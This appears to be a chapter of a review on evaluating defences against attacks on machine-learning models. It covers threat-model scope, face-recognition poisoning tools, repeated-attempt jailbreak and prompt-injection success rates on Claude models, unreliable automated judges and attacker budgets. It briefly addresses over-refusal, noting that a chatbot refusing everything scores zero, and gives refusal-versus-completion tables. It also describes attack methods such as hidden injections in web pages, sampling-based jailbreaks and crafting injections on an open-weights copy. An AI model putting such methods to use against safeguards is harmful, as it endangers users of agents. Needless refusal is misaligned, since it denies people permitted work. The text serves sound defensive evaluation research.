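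What the attacker asks for also doesn't determine on its own whether an attack is within the threat model. If a web page contains a hidden request for weapon instructions, the goal is typical of a jailbreak, but the request arrives in the data. *BASIS* allows the attacker to insert any instructions there, so this attack is within its threat model.

Designers who advertise protection against malicious prompts in general need to test against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Nasr and colleagues used HarmBench for jailbreak defences and AgentDojo, among other tests, for injection defences. A good result on one kind of text may not carry over to the other. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that retrieved documents and tool results may have quite different statistical properties from chat messages, which are the only text some detectors are tested on.

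Claims can differ in smaller ways too:

- *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates a plain harmful request from the same request disguised by an attack. If the model already answers the plain version, its answer to the disguised one is a safety failure, but it doesn't show that the disguise worked.
- The final version of *BASIS* aims to stop the injections that would succeed and let through those that the model would ignore anyway. A tester who counts every undetected injection as a failure is testing a different claim.
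- *AlcaTRAz* considers only attackers who want harmful content. Somebody might instead try to make the defence block ordinary answers, and its tests on harmless requests cover that only in part.

### Who moves first

A defence may also fail because its designers tested it with the attacker and defender moving in the wrong order. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) studied Fawkes and LowKey, two tools that slightly alter people's photos before they post them online. If a company trains a face recognition system on copies of these photos, the system is supposed to learn misleading features and then fail to recognise the same people in unaltered photos, such as those from a security camera.

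The user has to alter a photo before a company copies it, but the company can choose its model years later. The usual tests did not cover this because they had only one round, in which a user alters some photos and a company trains a model on them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a contest with many rounds, in which the company keeps all the old photos and can return to them whenever a better method appears.

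The researchers tested the photo-altering tools on more than 50,000 photos of 530 celebrities. A standard recognition model had an error rate of 55% to 77% for people who had altered all their online photos, compared with 8% for people who had not. To simulate a company adapting to the tools, the researchers ran the public tools on other people's photos and trained the model to treat the altered and original versions alike. Its error rate for users of the tools dropped to that of the average person. Another model detected altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

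A company could also wait for a newer recognition model that the defence doesn't fool. Fawkes, released in July 2020, gave no protection against MagFace, a recognition model released the following March. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of OpenAI's image model CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

Updating the tool did not restore the protection. A new version of Fawkes caused a 100% error rate in the model it targeted when the user had altered every photo with it, but the rate was 6% when half the photos had been altered with the old version. The researchers reject the idea of an arms race between the tools and the companies because users cannot go back and protect photos that have already been collected.

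The company's task may have been easier in the experiments than it would be in practice, because the photos were well prepared and only one person used the tool at a time. But the argument about the order of moves doesn't depend on the exact error rates.

Whether these results count as a break depends on what the tools' designers claimed. Fawkes's designers claimed strong protection against unauthorised recognition models, with no end date, so their claim covered later and adapted models. A claim limited to the models of 2020 would have excluded newer ones, but it would have been of little use to somebody whose photos stay online for decades.

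The advantage shifts to the person being filmed when they try to fool a camera that is already in use, for instance with makeup or patterned glasses. The operator has committed to a model, and the wearer can adapt to it.

Early work on detecting adversarial examples also left the order of moves unclear. Gilmer and colleagues point out that some papers did not say whether a detector should withstand attacks designed after its release or only catch attacks already in use. Other researchers then assumed the first goal and broke many of the detectors. A spam filter retrained daily on new spam may be useful even if an attacker can beat today's version. A fair test of such a filter has to let the operator retrain it in response to attacks.

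### Disputes about access

In 2026, two research teams disagreed over whether an attack on a method for auditing AI models was in scope, because one assumed the attacker controlled the model's weights before the audit and the other assumed the attacker never touched them.

An exclusion may also be ambiguous. *BASIS* assumes that the attacker cannot access the model's internal states. But if the model's weights are public, an attacker can download a copy, use its internal states to search for an effective injection, and then plant only the finished text in the data field. It is unclear whether the assumption excludes this attack, because the attacker uses the internal states of an identical copy rather than those of the running system. Designers should specify whether they mean to exclude it, and a tester who uses it should report doing so.

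### How narrow a threat model may be

The argument for testing a defence only within its stated threat model is that an attacker with no restrictions could beat every defence, so testers could not tell good defences from bad ones. Carlini and colleagues also point out that comparing two defences makes sense only under the same threat model. They accept that limits on pixel changes don't match real threats well, but defend them as a useful exercise because a model that cannot withstand small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker too.

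But designers can satisfy the scope rule with a claim that covers no real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues object to limiting attackers to small changes. They found this limit in well over fifty papers, many of which presented the work as a matter of security. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could exploit only by making changes nobody would notice, and found no convincing example.

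Someone who wants to make self-driving cars crash can knock over a stop sign or put a bag over it, which takes no expertise and works every time. Yet a common justification for research on small changes to images was that somebody might alter the sign. Spammers compose their pictures from scratch, so they don't need to keep changes small. A driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can use a spray that overexposes photos of the licence plate, so neither software nor a person can read it.

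Gilmer and colleagues propose a simple check called the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified pictures and hopes the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers accuracy on these pictures makes the attack more likely to succeed. In the table from Kang and colleagues, training with a budget of 16 raises the error rate on ordinary pictures from 13.3% to 25.5%, so this attacker would succeed almost twice as often.

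Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with the others about how much weight to give such errors. In his view, it also matters whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it, and how often attackers turn up at all. If a defence costs $c$ percentage points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains $g$ points on attacked ones, it pays off when the share of attacked inputs is above

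$$p=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

With a loss of 5 points and a gain of 45, the break-even share is 10%. The paper gives a break-even share of 7.1% for one real defence. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't, and it relies on a fair measurement of $g$.

Claims about the attacker's knowledge can also be too narrow. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. If a designer claims to stop only such attackers, the claim is testable, and an attack that uses knowledge of the defence would not refute it. But the claim gives an operator little reason to use the defence, since anyone can read the paper that describes it.

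In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues say that a defence meant for security should have a precise threat model that describes a realistic attacker. They also call for broader tests when designers present a defence as a general improvement in robustness. For images, they suggest random rotations and shifts, common kinds of damage such as blur, and increasing amounts of random noise, none of which the designers should use in training. Adversarial training does not need these tests to support its usual claim, because that claim covers only a specific kind of change.

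The wording of the claim therefore determines what counts as a break. A small rotation that fools the classifier refutes a claim that the classifier is robust in general, but it is out of scope if the designers claim only to stop changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. A critic can argue that the narrower claim isn't worth making, but that is a different objection from saying that the defence is broken.

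### Reporting an out-of-scope result

Song and colleagues give a good example of how to report such attacks. They printed the proven limit on attack success next to their own success rate, explained that the limit did not apply to their attacker, and stated that the defence was not broken. For the classifier of Mądry and colleagues, they included the best result from an attack within the threat model and warned that it was not directly comparable with theirs.

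A critic should name the part of the threat model that the attack exceeds and explain why a real attacker might do the same. Running the attack on an undefended model shows whether the defence helps, makes no difference or makes matters worse. If some successful inputs are within the claimed limits, the critic should count them separately and report them as breaks.

In 2018, a fair summary of the digit classifier's results would have been that the best published attack within the limit of 0.3 per pixel succeeded on about 10% of digits, and that an attacker who could redraw the background succeeded every time. Readers need the first result to know that the classifier did what its designers claimed, and the second to know that it fails where attackers can redraw the background.

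When the claim is unclear, the critic can ask the designers what they meant and publish the result under each reading. The designers may then state an exclusion they had left out, which makes the next version of the claim easier to test. But if the original wording covered the attack, the attack still refutes the original claim.

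## Attempts, computing power and the scoring of success

An attack can stay within a defence's threat model and still produce a misleading success rate. Without changing the defence, testers can raise the rate by allowing more attempts or using a more lenient judge, and lower it by choosing harder goals.

### When two success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares attack success rates to survival rates in a drug trial. A trial could not fairly compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, because more patients survive two years than three whichever drug they take. Similarly, two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and each estimate is accurate.

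Four choices determine what a success rate estimates: the goals the attacker pursues, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's access and the model's settings), the number of attempts at each goal, and the criterion for success. The judge is supposed to apply that criterion but may do so badly.

One of their examples of an invalid comparison comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested their jailbreak, Generation Exploitation, against GCG on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation leaves the harmful request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The published success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. However, Huang's team collected 392 responses to each request with their own method, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. With GCG, they collected one response per request.

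If $p_g$ is the chance that one attempt at goal $g$ succeeds, and attempts at the same goal are independent, the success rate with $K$ attempts is

$$\alpha_K=\mathbb{E}_{g}\big[1-(1-p_g)^K\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_g$ is the average over goals. For a goal with a 1% chance per attempt, 392 attempts raise the chance of at least one success to $1-0.99^{392}$, or 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show which method is better. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 chances, using the prompts it produces during its 500-step search.

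Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. A single response succeeded about 20% of the time under nearly all the settings, but the success rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings became more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. For example, if two requests have chances of 40% and 0%, their average success rate is 20% with one attempt each and about 50% with 49. If the chances are 35% and 5%, the average with one attempt is still 20%, but with 49 it is about 96%.

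Simple repetition can therefore rival an elaborate jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts, but tried the undisguised requests only once. Chouldechova's team sent the same undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each, with very random sampling, and succeeded on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and most scored below 60%. The two studies did not use identical judges, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but anyone proposing a new jailbreak should show that it beats repetition with the same number of attempts.

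Attack success rates can also mislead when the test requests don't clearly break the rules in question. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activities. When Chouldechova's team read the ten requests in that category, they found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the rules plainly allowed. Answering a permitted request isn't a safety failure, so a high success rate on these requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

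### Repeated attempts on Claude models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published success rates for prompt injection after one, ten and a hundred attempts. The figures come from a chart in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, which Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribed. The last row gives the rates that Opus 4.5 would have had if every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance:

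| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.5 with independent attempts | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |

The last figure is $1-(1-0.047)^{100}$. The real rate is far lower because successes cluster in some cases, while every attempt fails in others. A very simple model, in which 63% of the cases have a 7.5% chance of success per attempt and the other 37% are immune, fits the curve well. It gives 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0% for the three rates.

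In that model, further attempts would gain almost nothing. But the results also fit other explanations. If each attempt on a case had a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a hundred attempts would usually all fail, while several thousand would usually include at least one success. The curve therefore can't be reliably extended beyond the number of attempts made by Gray Swan, which ran the test.

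The attacks came from a public contest, and Gray Swan had picked ones that worked on several models. The curve therefore describes an attacker who works through known attacks rather than one who learns from each failure. In the system card, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic warns that a determined attacker with time to study a particular weakness would probably do better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a more recent curve, from a newer Gray Swan test with 37 scenarios and 1,804 stored attacks. The success rate was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. The curve is almost straight, as it would be however unevenly the weaknesses were spread, because $1-(1-p)^K$ is very close to $Kp$ when success is this rare. The rate after fifteen attempts did differ between settings, at 4.1% when the model controlled a computer through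 its screen and 0.0% when it used ordinary tools.

The same system card reports a very different test of coding agents, with an attacker program called Shade. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against the newer ones. The table compares the two tests:

| Model | Stored attacks: success within 15 attempts | Shade: successful attempts | Shade: scenarios broken |
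|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best against the stored attacks, but Opus 5 did better against Shade. Coding was not an especially weak area for Fable 5.1 in the stored-attack test, where its attack success rate after fifteen attempts on the coding scenarios was only 0.3%. The most likely reason for the contrast is that Shade had practised on the same scenarios used in its test.

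Successes cluster in some scenarios here too. If each attempt had an independent 9.26% chance of success, Shade would almost certainly have broken every scenario within 200 attempts, but it failed to break nine. How useful a safeguard looks also depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. When Anthropic added probes, which check incoming data for injected instructions before the model acts on it, the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 fell by 78%, to 2.05%, but the number of broken scenarios fell by only 42%, to 18.

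The share of successful attempts is more relevant when an attacker gets one try at each victim, and the share of broken scenarios is more relevant when the attacker can keep trying against the same target. Even a tiny success rate per attempt can be dangerous, because an attacker can send the same email to many inboxes. At a rate of 0.1%, sending it to a thousand inboxes would produce one victim on average, although the same text might work on many of them or on none.

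### How reported figures lose their conditions

The measured success rate of attacks can change even when the model does not. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reproduces the figures from the launch of Opus 5 in July: 0.2% after one attempt and 2.0% after fifteen. In September, the system card for Fable 5.1 gave 0.4% and 4.8% for the same model. By then, the test had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic had switched on classifiers that can pass a request to an older model. On the September version of the test, the rate after fifteen attempts was almost four-fifths lower for Fable 5.1, at 1.0%, than for Opus 5. Comparing that 1.0% with the July figure for Opus 5 would suggest that the risk had only halved.

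Gray Swan's contests create another imbalance, because participants tailor their attacks to the models in the contest. Those models tend to do worse when Gray Swan later replays the attacks, so Anthropic now reports results only for models that were not in the contests.

Some other figures for Opus 4.5 cannot be compared with the 63.0%. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic reported that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated environment, but these percentages are shares of individual attacks, counting only those the model encountered.

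Even specialists can confuse such figures. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% to Shade's attacks on coding agents, but for that test the system card gives 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after 200, with the model's extended reasoning switched on.

### Errors by automated judges

Tests often produce more answers than people can read, so testers use a language model or a trained classifier as the judge. If people have labelled a sample of the answers, testers can measure the judge's errors by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the answers it calls harmful that are harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful answers that it catches.

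Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges on 596 answers, each labelled by three people. The HarmBench classifier is a model trained for this task, and the others are small general-purpose models following a short instruction. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, is the attack success rate that each judge would report for the same 596 answers:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
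|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

A paper could therefore report anything from 3% to 53% for the same answers, depending on the judge. Gao did not tune the general-purpose models' instructions, and larger models might do much better. The test still shows that a judge with high precision can be nearly useless, because it may miss most harmful answers.

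Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false positives. This works well for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%. For Qwen2.5-7B it makes the estimate slightly worse, lowering it from 8% to just under 8% when the true figure is 45%. To correct for missed successes as well, a tester would have to divide the result by the judge's recall.

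A judge can also distort a comparison between two models. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where ASR is the reported rate and $\alpha$ the true one. TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for recall, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers that the judge calls harmful. Suppose attacks on two models both succeed half the time. If the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on one model's answers, it reports 46%. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.3 on the other's, it reports 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its overall accuracy gives no hint of the problem. This can happen in practice. Claude 2.1, for instance, had an unusual way of declining requests that two kinds of judge often mistook for compliance.

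In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on answers from jailbreak experiments. People labelled 6,642 answers from four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to undisguised requests, and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's.

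This result is less damning than it sounds, because people labelled only the answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out easy cases such as plain refusals, so the study doesn't measure the judges' recall on all the answers an attack produces. But a paper would normally count the answers in the sample as successes, so errors on them matter a great deal.

Schwinn and colleagues also found that false positives can reverse the ranking of attacks. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes many small random changes to a prompt and keeps the most harmful-looking answer, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. In an invented example, attack A has a reported rate of 90% and a judge precision of 0.3, which gives a corrected rate of 27%. Attack B has a reported rate of 60% and a judge precision of 0.75, which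 gives 45%.

Repeated attempts make this kind of error much worse. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, an attacker who collects 392 harmless answers to a request has a 98% chance of at least one "success". A real attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would give the same result, so testers can't tell the two apart from the success rate alone. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request. Schwinn and colleagues therefore advise testers to collect several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges had limited benefit because, for some requests, nearly all of them made the same mistake.

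Testers also have to measure the judge's precision on the attack under test. A judge may wrongly count answers as successes more often when an attack produces garbled or evasive ones, so a figure measured on one attack can be wrong for another.

A judge's false positives matter most when the claim is that an attack works, and the successes it misses matter most when the claim is that a defence works. In the browser test, Anthropic used a model that caught nearly all successful attacks but raised some false alarms, so the reported rates probably overstate the risk from those attacks.

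### Vague goals

Judges make so many errors partly because harm is hard to define. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, contrast language models with image classifiers. For a classifier, the attacker has to cause a wrong label, the threat model limits the change to each pixel, and the tester can count mistakes. There is no equally precise definition of a harmful chatbot response. People without expertise in a subject also struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work.

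The range of permitted attacks is vague too. Most researchers let a jailbreak contain any text, but some successes are trivial. If a user types out harmful text and the model repeats it on request, the output is harmful but contains no new information.

Rando and colleagues describe another problem. Suppose a defence blocks every answer that a particular language model considers harmful, and the tester uses the same model as the judge. The defence will always get a perfect score, even if the model misses most harmful answers. A filter that only resembles the judge would gain a smaller but still undeserved advantage.

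Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later team may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers who want to understand attacks should work on narrow, formal problems, as the field did with small changes to pixels. For research on real security, they suggest that an attack that causes obvious harm can justify the work, even if nobody can measure the harm precisely. They want researchers to state in each paper whether they aim to understand attacks or to study real security.

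Their argument applies most strongly to jailbreaks. With agents, testers can often set a concrete goal and use ordinary code to check whether the attack achieved it. AgentDojo, for example, checks whether money has left an account. This makes success much less vague, though the attacker can still write anything in the injected text.

### Refusals and lost usefulness

A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. To detect this, testers need to measure how the defended system handles harmless requests and ordinary tasks. In one test of coding agents, Anthropic used 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as checking a website for security holes, and ran each ten times:

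| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

Sonnet 5 refused the most malicious requests but completed the fewest legitimate ones. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, refused almost as many malicious requests and completed more legitimate ones. Readers who saw only the first column would miss this difference.

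The harmless requests need to include ones that resemble attacks, since a filter is unlikely to block a request for a cake recipe. The share of harmless requests in real traffic also affects what fraction of a filter's alarms are correct. Suppose a filter catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. On a test set that is half attacks, 99% of its alarms are correct. If an operator uses the same filter on a million messages, of which 100 are attacks, it catches 90 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

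An agent's usefulness is usually measured by the share of tasks it completes. The effect of a defence on that share can depend heavily on the model and the tasks, as results for CaMeL show. CaMeL plans an agent's actions before the agent reads outside data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that an agent built on OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with the defence and 84% without it. In the *AutoDojo* tests, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 40 percentage points instead of 7. A single figure for lost usefulness can therefore mislead as badly as a single attack success rate.

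### The dispute over the attacker's budget

Researchers disagree about how much computing power and access a test should give the attacker. Athalye and colleagues wrote that artificial limits on computing power, such as a cap of a few thousand attack steps, are not meaningful. On this view, a defence that an attacker can break with a few days of computing offers no real protection. Nasr and colleagues similarly allow the attacker ample computing power.

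One reason for this view is that an attacker can often reuse a successful attack. Anthropic points out that a single malicious text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so a few days of work may be enough to attack thousands of people. The attacker may not need access to the target while preparing. In another browser test, attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded against newer models when extra safeguards were off.

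Eykholt and colleagues argue that such threat models are too generous to attackers. They examine a published attack on software that looks for suspicious access to patients' records. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, opens extra records in a pattern that keeps the software from flagging the one they want. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detection model, which hospital staff would not normally have. Anyone with that knowledge would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the detector altogether.

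The attacker also needs to know who else has been opening records. In the version with partial knowledge, the attacker knew 30% of a week's activity, or nearly 25,000 requests. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would account for 140 requests a week. Their estimate ignores what the doctor might learn from colleagues, but the gap is very large.

Apruzzese and colleagues likewise argue that real attackers rarely have the access researchers assume, and rarely use gradients. A test that assumes both can lead designers to reject a cheap protection that would stop most of the attacks an operator faces. Eykholt and colleagues add that the standard threat model prevents defenders from using an attacker's visible preparations, such as many unusual queries, to stop the attack early.

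Anthropic also argues, about its own tests with Shade, that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking and that every extra attempt makes detection more likely. The argument benefits the company because it makes the 31 broken scenarios look less alarming, but the point about detection is reasonable for a service that monitors repeated attempts.

Testing with unlimited attackers can also hide useful differences in how hard defences are to break. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, people broke MELON, but on one model it made successful submissions about 28 times rarer. A simple list of broken defences would treat MELON like no defence at all, even though a reduction that large could deter an attacker who has to pay for each try or risks being caught.

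Much of the disagreement comes from treating every kind of budget alike. Attackers can run computations on their own machines for as long as they like without the defender knowing. Computing also gets cheaper, so a defence that relies on its cost will weaken with time. But the operator of a running service can count queries, charge for them and close accounts. A limit on queries is a fair part of a threat model if the operator enforces it. The limit is then part of the defence, so the test should include an attacker who tries to get round it, for instance by spreading queries over many accounts or practising on a similar model.

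The attacker in a test should therefore match the conclusion that the tester wants to draw:

| Test | What it can support |
|---|---|
| Stored attacks, one attempt each | An estimate of how often those attacks work when somebody tries them once |
| The same attacks with repeated attempts | An estimate of how the risk grows with repetition, up to the number of attempts tested |
| An adaptive attacker with realistic access and a limit on queries | An estimate of the risk from attackers of that skill and access, if the operator enforces the limit |
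| An adaptive attacker with full knowledge and ample computing | Proof of a weakness if the attack succeeds, and the best available evidence of robustness if it fails |

The restricted attacker in *AutoDojo* learns only how often an injection worked, so it belongs in the third row. Its 28.0% success rate against PIGuard is useful to an operator whose attackers have no better information. An operator who expects attackers to run their own copy of PIGuard and practise against it would need the fourth kind of test.
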